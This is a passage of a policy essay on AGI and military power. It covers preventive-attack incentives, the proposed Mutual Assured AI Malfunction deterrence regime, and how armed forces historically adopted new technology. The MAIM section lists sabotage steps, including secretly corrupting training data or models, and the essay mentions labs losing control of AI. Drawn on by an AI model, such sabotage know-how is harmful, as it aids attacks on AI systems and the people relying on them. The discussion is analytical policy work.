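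Acceleration could also run into limits, because experiments need chips and time however clever the researcher is. Rivals can copy published ideas or steal a model. Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", he argues that a close race would force everyone to abandon caution, and that only a healthy lead for the democracies would leave a margin for safety. A lead could be worth having for that reason even if it never decided a war.

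Recent work on cryptography strengthens the evidence for the imminence view. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), the two leading American laboratories, announced on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and are withholding their methods. They said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics but are not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the flaws do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers.

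The National Security Agency had already told operators of national security systems on December 2 to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the advisory to Anthropic papers that slightly weakened the mathematical case for two of the new standards but did not break either in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses described in their joint statement are unrelated to those papers.

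The discoveries needed no new weapons or reorganized army. They came from models that the public comparisons leave out, so a laboratory can have an important ability before outsiders can measure it. Slow adoption, which skeptics usually treat as a reason for calm, could help an attacker here. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, and Otto reports a federal deadline of 2030. If someone turned the flaws into a practical attack before then, one skilled team might be enough to use it, while the defenders would have to replace cryptography almost everywhere.

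Still, two companies found such weaknesses separately, and they warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. That suggests such a discovery would be hard to keep exclusive for long. Reading an enemy's messages can also be very valuable without being enough to win a war. Allied codebreakers read many German signals in the Second World War, but the Allies still needed ships, aircraft and several years of fighting to win.

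AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage only if automated research kept accelerating despite the limits on chips, rivals failed to copy the results, and the leader overcame a rival's nuclear arsenal before that rival caught up. The skeptics are right if any of these steps fails, and the nuclear step looks especially hard. But a state could win a regional war without overcoming a nuclear arsenal. It would need only a software advantage that lasted through the fighting, and the skeptics' case against such an advantage rests mainly on how quickly rivals have caught up so far.

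## Whether belief in imminent AGI invites preventive attack

Leaders go to war over what they believe, so a false belief about AGI could do as much damage as a true one. A government could stumble into the long wars that Lindsay warned about. If it were convinced that a rival would soon become dominant, it might also sabotage or attack the rival's AI project while it still could. Political scientists call such an action preventive because it aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, whereas a preemptive attack responds to an enemy attack that seems about to begin.

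War is costly, so two rival countries ought to prefer a deal in which the leader in AI promises not to abuse its future power. But once the leader was much stronger, nobody could make it keep the promise. Delaney applies this "commitment problem" to AI in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* Ukraine faces the same problem when it considers giving up land for a ceasefire, since without security guarantees Russia could later try to take more.

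### The cost of waiting and the cost of striking

Suppose country A's leaders put the harm of falling under country B's control at 100. They estimate p, the probability that B will soon build AGI, and d, the probability that AGI would then give B lasting dominance. If A waits, its expected harm is 100 × p × d. If A strikes, it suffers a harm of 20 from retaliation and lost trade, and has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project. If the strike fails, the original danger remains, so the expected harm of striking is 20 + 50 × p × d. Striking looks less harmful to A than waiting whenever p × d is above 0.4.

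| What A's leaders believe | p | d | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near and decisive | 90% | 80% | 72 | 56 | Strike |
| AGI is probably not near | 20% | 80% | 16 | 28 | Wait |
| AGI is near but probably not decisive | 90% | 10% | 9 | 24.5 | Wait |
| Both are somewhat likely | 60% | 60% | 36 | 38 | Wait |

Strong doubt about either point removes the motive to attack, because the two probabilities multiply. Even leaders with moderate doubts about both would narrowly prefer to wait. The calculation doesn't depend on whether B can really build AGI.

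The choice also depends on the weapon, and skepticism about near-term AGI is less likely to prevent a cyberattack than a missile strike. If B has nuclear weapons and A expects a strike to bring a loss of 60, no belief about AGI can justify one, because a strike prevents a loss of at most 50. A covert cyberattack might bring a loss of only 2 and have a 20 percent chance of working. It would look worthwhile whenever p × d was above 0.1. Even the leaders in the second row, who think AGI is probably not near, would order it.

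These numbers are invented. They show what leaders would have to believe before attacking, and say nothing about how many leaders believe it.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state that already had AGI would know it was possible, and might expect its new capabilities to make a strike easier and more effective.

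In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reports that RAND's later work on the question lists four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. In the example, the last variable would change the figure of 100, since B's dominance would matter less if B seemed likely to leave A alone. Clark adds that slow diffusion lowers the danger, because countries that expect to catch up have less reason to attack.

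The risk of provoking a preventive attack is a good argument against exaggerating what AGI would do, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far away. If a rival were about to gain lasting dominance, leaders would want to know, even if knowing might tempt them to attack. A government that had dismissed AGI for years might also change its mind after one alarming intelligence report, and would then have to improvise a response.

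### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that the temptation to attack can be a source of stability. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. If every state knows this, none should make such a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the AI superpowers are already in this situation.

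A state that believes a rival will soon build AGI could have two reasons to attack. It might fear that the rival would use a superintelligence to dominate it, or that the rival would lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The second fear doesn't depend on AGI being decisive in war, so a government that doubts AGI would be decisive could still want to stop a rival's project.

The threatened sabotage would escalate in steps:

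1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt training data or the model itself, so that it performs poorly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data center's cooling or power.
4. Missiles or bombs hit data centers or their power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want the powers to agree on what these steps are, build large data centers away from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because satellites could easily spot the site and China would not wait for the United States to finish. In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they reversed the roles and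 asked how Washington might reasonably respond if Beijing were about to pull far ahead.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar "Threat of Sabotage" regime and suggests that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves. Critics doubt that the threat would work so neatly.

A threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's response to the proposal, objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Mazarr repeats the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different times in different fields. The best candidate for a red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is fully autonomous AI research, rather than research that people do with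 AI's help. But AI's share of the work can rise month by month, and two governments could easily disagree about when people had stopped playing an important part in it.

A state considering a preventive attack would have to detect its rival's progress toward AGI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than those who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) acknowledge. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

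In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following technical developments inside US projects. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. However, developers often don't know how capable their next model will be, so spies can't steal that knowledge from them.

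Whether an attack could destroy a rival's project depends partly on how many sites it would have to hit. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a smaller target, the leading project's main data centers, which nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that burying a data center would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. Even a successful attack might only delay progress. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that better algorithms and chips don't depend on any one site, and that developers may learn to train models on computers spread over many places.

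The attacker also has to consider retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI could make the leading projects very resistant to hackers, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A government might then start a nuclear war by firing on a data center because it wrongly believed the world's most advanced AI was being trained there.

Their most interesting objection is that MAIM works only if the main powers already believe in it. IAPS notes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. That doubt makes a Chinese attack less likely. But it could be more dangerous for only one side to be skeptical than for both, because Beijing might start a huge training run without realizing how threatening it looked to Washington.

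One argument for MAIM is that governments may be tempted to sabotage each other's projects with or without a written doctrine, and agreed steps seem better than improvised ones. Mazarr replies that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward, because the threat of mutual destruction kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM needs first strikes to remain possible.

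RAND's researchers would rather prevent such strikes or make them fail. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and harden its own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the AI industry more resilient. In the worked example, if hardening cut the chance of a successful strike from 50 to 25 percent, the leaders who were sure of AGI would lose 74 by striking and 72 by waiting, so they would wait.

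Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers left vulnerable because they expect that vulnerability to discourage a race. They compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. Hardening data centers is better if the main danger is a mistaken attack, but worse if the main danger is that somebody wins the race or loses control of the AI.

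### Two papers against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a government that takes AGI seriously would defeat its own purpose by racing to build it first. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage and states put survival first, rivals have good reason to attack before they lose the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum develop the case with a simple game in which each country chooses whether to race. The table gives one country's payoffs before and after their revisions, and higher numbers are better.

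| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The country races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

Under the original payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would do better if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing raises the risk of several catastrophes, including preventive war. They cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain decisive power. For example, rivals could steal the winner's model, or the winner could lose control of its AI.

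They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That's right in the usual strict sense, but in the revised table racing still never does worse than not racing, and it does better if the rival races. A cautious government might therefore race anyway.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival is certain to race when the country does, racing yields 1. If the country holds back and the rival races with probability q, holding back yields 3 × (1 − q), which is better as long as q is below two thirds. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the calculation shows that restraint can be the better choice even when there's a substantial chance that the rival will race. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

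Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung returned to the subject in October 2026 with Matthew Rendall, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The three think AGI may be well on its way and that superintelligence could follow quickly, yet they oppose a race because the United States could lose it, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. Opposing a race therefore doesn't require skepticism about AGI. The paper is not independent support for the 2025 one, since two of its authors are the same.

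Rendall and colleagues are undecided about whether AI would lead to preventive war. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over ostensibly harmless research, policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not stop a rival's program. Still, Washington risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is another possible cause of war. Rendall and colleagues add that disbelief in superintelligence makes war less likely but could also lead states to neglect the risk of AI escaping control.

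### What states have done

States have attacked to prevent future threats. In 1914 the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted war before Russia finished rearming. The belief behind an attack can also be false. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly out of fear of weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

In 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in minutes, and all of them returned. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the attack pushed Iraq to start a secret weapons program, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical path. If bombing a data center had the same effect, the targeted country would take AGI more seriously and hide its next project better.

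The precedents that Hendrycks and colleagues cite are mostly cases of restraint. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but no American president ordered them. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, then let China test a bomb in 1964. For actual sabotage, they cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and slowed Iran's enrichment for a time without ending it.

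Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and neither did Iran when the Stuxnet cyberattack damaged its centrifuges. China and the United States both have them, so Osirak is a poor guide to whether either would bomb the other's data centers, and Stuxnet is a better guide to what they might try.

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project because it feared AGI. Rendall and colleagues still treated preventive war over AI as a possibility and cited no instance of it. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing has reasoned this way so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

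The lack of a known preventive attack is good evidence that no missile strikes have occurred, since they would be hard to conceal. It is much weaker evidence that no covert sabotage has occurred, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference and a victim might blame a bug.

Export controls are the closest thing to preventive action on the public record. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow its military progress. These controls can share a motive with sabotage, but they destroy nothing and a government can reverse them quickly. They also cost little enough that leaders can adopt them without believing in AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss them separately from MAIM, mainly as a way to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states.

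Controls can still contribute to a war. The American oil embargo of 1941 helped persuade Japan's leaders to attack before their fuel ran out. Recently, though, Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on AI chips and allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as Rendall and colleagues note. A government that believed China was about to gain permanent dominance through AI would be very unlikely to sell it these chips.

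## How long armed forces take to absorb new technology

A lead in AI should worry a rival only if the leader's armed forces could use the better AI before the rival caught up. Scholars of military innovation have found that armies and navies often need years or decades to make good use of an important new technology. Most of the evidence is historical, but there is now some data from the Pentagon's chatbot service.

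### Money and reorganization

Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory long before he began criticizing plans for AGI. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that two requirements, money and organizational capital, largely determine which states and groups adopt a new way of fighting. Organizational capital is roughly an institution's ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates.

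| Innovation | Money needed | Organizational change needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies sided with the United States, dropped out, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter carriers. |
| Nuclear weapons | High, but falling over time | Low | Few states built them at first, and the falling cost later let in others. |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not. |

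Inventing something first doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage. Britain launched the first dreadnought in 1906, and the new battleship was so much better than earlier ones that it devalued Britain's own large fleet. Germany had fewer old ships to replace and narrowed the gap.

Horowitz's theory implies that some uses of AI will spread much faster than others. An office chatbot is cheap and doesn't disturb the chain of command. AI that planned an air campaign would force commanders to decide who may approve its plans, retrain their staffs and perhaps close whole headquarters. The theory therefore suggests that many armed forces would adopt the chatbot and few would adopt the planner, but it doesn't predict how many years either would take.

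An organization's flexibility is also hard to measure in advance. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as his measure, but critics in the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF argued that its size would be a better one.

### Electricity

Ding's theory is about whole economies. He studies general-purpose technologies, which have so many uses that they eventually change most industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes through far more of its industry. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, while American companies used computers more widely. Ding thinks the countries that did best had education systems that trained many ordinary engineers.

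*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a debate with Ding about his book. Daniel Drezner finds the book's history persuasive but of limited use for the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can get an early indication from how many different kinds of patents use a technology's vocabulary.

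Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, extend the theory to war by studying electricity. They find that its military effects were broad, late and partly indirect. The effects were late because replacing a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the work. Electric motors supplied slightly less than 5 percent of mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. The main productivity gains came in the 1920s, about four decades after the first practical dynamos. Electrified factories had a large indirect effect on war. Britain had 154 airplanes in August 1914, and four years later its electrified factories were building 30,000 a year.

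Armed forces adopted radio unevenly. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set of radios until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Even Bradley Fiske, who spent his career promoting electricity in the Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Others expected far too much of electricity. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch.

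Ding and Dafoe also compare Britain with Russia. Before the First World War, some Russian submarines were as good as any foreign ones, so the navy could master a difficult new weapon. But Russia's electrical industry was weak, and in 1914 one of its two main armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted Russian marching orders and won a crushing victory.

A lead in AI could still be dangerous even if armed forces adopt the technology slowly, which complicates the skeptics' case. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that commercial AI might spread quickly to many armed forces and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe, by contrast, expect slow adoption to favor countries with a strong AI industry, possibly for decades. The advantage would then go to the country with the most people who can apply AI, which might not be the one that built AGI first.

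Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timeline, its full military effects could take until around the 2050s. They add about 40 years to the early 2010s, when deep learning took off. The estimate depends heavily on this starting point, since counting from 1956, when AI got its name, would have put the full effects in the 1990s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case can't establish a general rule and that adoption may be getting faster. Steam's history supports the second point. According to a 2025 IMF article, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's gains came only after 1830, more than 50 years after James Watt's engine went on sale.

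### Aircraft carriers, 1929 to 1944

War can shorten the delay considerably. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones 2026) describes how the US Navy learned to use aircraft carriers. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* launched a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal, and in 1932 the *Lexington* did the same to Pearl Harbor. Official evaluations focused on the operational problems, and the Navy remained built around battleships. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King issued guidance against using carriers for sustained strikes.

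The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 crippled the American battleships, so the Navy had to rely on its carriers. It often used them badly during the Guadalcanal campaign of late 1942, when they worked alone or in loose pairs, with improvised communications and unreliable direction of their fighters, and Japan sank two of them. Commanders then wrote up what had gone wrong, and the Pacific Fleet issued new doctrine in mid-1943. By early 1944 its Task Force 58 could send a continuous flow of aircraft against a target from many carriers at once.

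The Navy experimented for more than a decade in peacetime without reorganizing around the carrier, then reorganized within about two years of serious failures. Earlier historians gave more of the credit to new ships and better aircraft, which did help. But Japan had begun the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots, and its navy adapted more slowly. More recently, Ukraine's rapid adoption of drones suggests that armed forces can change quickly when fighting for survival.

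Historical cases like these can show that a useful technology may exist for years without changing how wars are fought, and what caused the delay. But we can't use them to predict how long AI will take, because there have been only a few general-purpose technologies and scholars chose these examples knowing how they ended. AI may also help organizations redesign themselves around it, which the dynamo could not do for factories.

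### Why better models might not help

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change, in *AI as Normal Technology*, depends on separating four things that people often lump together as "AI progress":

1. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns those methods into products.
3. Adoption is the decision by a person or organization to use a product.
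4. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, and it may require new organizations, habits and laws.

A breakthrough can speed up the first step without speeding up the others much. The AI program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely let them learn by crashing. Products that do well in tests can also fail in use. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but it missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

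They also distinguish access to AI from change in how people work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of work hours. Those numbers are now old. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 31 percent of adults reported interacting with AI several times a day, although that could include many uses outside work.

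*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up from September 2025, says that even self-improving AI would not escape these limits, because many of them lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks. On this view, the striking AI results of 2026 don't refute the argument, because they are mostly evidence about invention. That makes the argument hard to test with benchmarks. It would be much weaker if large organizations began to reorganize around AI within a year or two.

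Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a similar argument about the race with China. He calls it a "singularity delusion" to believe that whoever first builds AI able to write its own successor will win outright. In the council's podcast *The AI Trilemma*, recorded in June 2026, he predicts "enormous internal politics" inside any institution that adopts AI. Companies will have to settle who is liable for mistakes and whether customers agree to share their data. A country also needs data centers and electricity to run a model across its economy, so building the best model isn't enough to win.

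Most of Mallaby's examples come from business, and an army at war doesn't need customers' consent to adopt a technology. He also fears that an open-weight model as capable as Claude Mythos would give every criminal organization a devastating cyberweapon. He evidently doesn't expect internal politics to delay criminals' use of it much, so his argument about friction applies better to logistics than to hacking.

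### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened a chatbot service, GenAI.mil, to its staff on December 9, 2025. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, according to the department's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). DefenseScoop (2026) quoted Emil Michael as saying that the department had 80,000 AI users that December and 1.5 million by June 2026. By the end of August the service had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, and Fortune (2026) reported that military versions of ChatGPT and Grok were being added.

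This is very fast adoption by military standards, but some of it was mandatory. Brandi Vincent of DefenseScoop quoted a Navy spokesperson calling GenAI.mil the "mandated platform" for everyone in the Department of the Navy. Growth also slowed over the summer, perhaps because most of the people with suitable desk jobs had already tried the platform.

User counts are a poor measure of how much people use GenAI.mil. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user since December, fewer than two a week. This average understates current use because many people had joined recently, and a few heavy users may account for much of the total. Still, it makes it doubtful that the platform had 1.5 million daily users, as The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s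 AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported. A Department of War statement from June says only that over 1.6 million people "have used" the service.

According to the same statement, GenAI.mil has cut many tasks from months to days, and staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. The time savings would be impressive if typical, but the reported tasks include writing job descriptions and reports to Congress, and DefenseScoop describes the aim as reducing drudge work. In Horowitz's terms, this is low-cost adoption that leaves the organization much as it was. Ding and Dafoe would not consider an army electrified just because it had bought one dynamo, and an account on a chatbot service is a similar first step.

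Auditors could look for changes in operations, which user counts don't measure, by checking whether spare parts arrive sooner, whether a headquarters needs fewer people to write a plan, or whether units with AI beat similar units without it in exercises.

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon should reorganize as fast as it can. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, finds that rapid progress can be a reason to delay an expensive, irreversible commitment, because a better system may soon arrive. A company with a large deployment may be ahead of its competitors, or it may be locked into a design that can't incorporate later models. GenAI.mil reduces that risk by offering models from several companies.

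### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

The most serious reply to this history is that AI might handle much of its own adoption by learning on the job and adapting to each organization. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, sets out this view but calls current evidence mixed. People had adopted AI unusually quickly, but it had not yet produced clear gains across the economy. Electricity had a similar lag before it transformed manufacturing. In the 2025 roundtable on Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might be unique in driving its own diffusion, but Ding's response did not address the question.

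Suppose an air force wants AI to predict which spare parts its aircraft will need. Someone has to connect several old databases, correct the records and write the software. Today's AI agents can do much of that work, which might once have taken a contractor months. They can also draft the security paperwork, but an official still has to accept the risk, and squadron commanders still have to order parts based on the AI's predictions. A few months of accurate predictions might persuade them. AI would shorten the technical steps a great deal but the human ones only somewhat.

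Armed forces might need to reorganize even less for AGI than for current AI. They absorb many thousands of recruits every year without reorganizing, because people can read manuals, ask questions and fit into existing jobs. An AI that could do the same in any desk job might spread much faster than electricity did. This is the strongest reason to doubt forecasts like Ding and Dafoe's, which assume that users must rebuild their institutions around a tool. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the related point that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is not much like past technologies.

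The main remaining limit would be permission, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of. In peacetime, a general can refuse to let an AI approve targets, however quickly it learned the job. But a government can remove this limit faster than any other. If it were losing a war, it might waive months of testing and approvals within hours, and would then depend on systems that nobody had properly tried against an enemy.

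## Earlier defense technologies that were oversold

Some skeptics expect AGI to resemble defense projects that never did what their promoters promised, rather than electricity, radio and the aircraft carrier, which were slow to change war but worked. In 2023 Lindsay wrote that military AI had fallen short of the hype for over 50 years, and joked that war at machine speed is always ten years away. In his account, each generation of AI raises hopes of fast, automated war, then brings disappointment, a few practical uses and a more complicated bureaucracy.

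### Igloo White

By 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam and wanted a roughly $1 billion barrier against infiltration into the South. In Laos, aircraft would drop sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's jungle supply route, and the signals would guide air strikes. The Joint Chiefs and the senior commanders in the Pacific opposed the idea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), but McNamara went ahead.

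The Laotian part, Igloo White, began operating in late 1967. Some 20,000 sensors detected engine noise or ground vibrations, and planes relayed the signals to two IBM computers in Thailand. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, quotes Senator Barry Goldwater calling the sensors "one of the greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder". Nalty puts the cost at $1.68 billion for surveillance equipment, another $450 million for laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft, and about $200 million a year to run the system.

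The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. In one year it claimed more trucks than the American embassy believed North Vietnam owned, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the number of trucks claimed as destroyed roughly matched the number North Vietnam imported, so the critics may have been too skeptical. But some of those imports were probably for the 1972 invasion, not to replace losses.

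Whatever the true number, Nalty concludes that the campaign only inconvenienced the enemy. The North Vietnamese hid their roads under greenery, played recordings of truck engines and hung buckets of urine in trees to fool the chemical sensors. In 1972 their tanks came all the way down the trail undetected.

Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* (2026) treats Igloo White as a precedent for the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that American forces used against Iran in 2026. Baker complains that the sensor network's own output was the only measure of its success, and that nobody outside had the standing to challenge it. This is slightly overstated, because the CIA did challenge the truck counts, although the bombing continued anyway.

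### Strategic Computing and "Star Wars"

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, billion-dollar program to advance "machine intelligence". *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the systems meant to win over the armed services: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy. The robotic vehicle and the pilot's associate did not succeed, and AI researchers returned to narrower problems for many years.

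Hardware was a major obstacle. An article in War on the Rocks calls computing power the key limit on AI at the time, and Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* describes how DARPA had to help its researchers pay for expensive machines. This obstacle shrank every year, and by 1989 a van at Carnegie Mellon University, partly funded by DARPA, could steer itself with a small neural network. When DARPA returned to the problem in the 2000s, it sponsored a project that produced Apple's Siri and the races that led to the first self-driving cars.

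Strategic Computing was only partly responsible for these later advances. Still, although someone who concluded in 1993 that machine intelligence was a fantasy would have been right about the rest of that decade, they would have been badly wrong about the 2020s.

In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *AI and National Security*, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has been involved in debates about military computing since the 1980s, called the program "very similar" to much of what is happening today. The ambitions are similar, but the machines are so different that the slowness of computers in 1985 is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

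Lindsay relies more on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in 1983 and critics called "Star Wars". The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on its software and published his reasons in 1985. He argued that the software would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against missiles and decoys whose behavior nobody could know in advance. Programmers normally make military software reliable by fixing it in the field, but they would have no time to do that during such a short war. Parnas did not expect 20 years of research to change this, and Lindsay thinks 20 years was far too conservative.

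Parnas also dismissed AI, but he was writing about an older kind, as Lindsay acknowledges. His argument about testing still applies to modern AI, which may find far more of the errors in a program but can't tell what an enemy's secret decoy will do. The argument is strongest for tasks that can't be rehearsed, such as a disarming nuclear strike. It is much weaker against AI for planning supply routes, because an army can try out the plans every day and correct them.

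### Networks and Future Combat Systems

Around 2000, Pentagon reformers promised a "revolution in military affairs", in which sensors, precise weapons and fast communications would let a small force defeat a large one. One part of this vision was "network-centric warfare", which meant linking units so that they all shared the same picture of the battlefield. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka popularized the idea in a 1998 article. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the wider promise of digital warfare as efficiency, with armed forces achieving their strategic goals while saving time, labor, lives and money. The funding came from many budgets, so there is no single figure for the revolution's cost.

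The 2003 invasion of Iraq partly fulfilled the promise, since Baghdad fell in three weeks. But *Kill Chain* recounts that Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders and none killed the intended person. The strikes failed because the intelligence was imprecise, even though the bombs were accurate. American troops then spent years fighting an insurgency that better networks did not prevent.

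These technologies did have some success. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a scholarly roundtable, notes that China studied the American victories and adopted similar technologies to keep American forces, especially carriers, away from its coast, so it presumably saw some value in them.

Future Combat Systems was the Army's attempt to build entire brigades around the network idea, with new manned and unmanned vehicles to replace the existing ones. Development began in 2003. In 2006 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), warned that the program still lacked firm requirements, mature technologies and a realistic cost estimate. In 2009 GAO told Congress that nobody yet knew whether the concept would work. The defense secretary's office did not actively oversee the program until its last two years, according to Nextgov's *Future Combat Systems* (2009).

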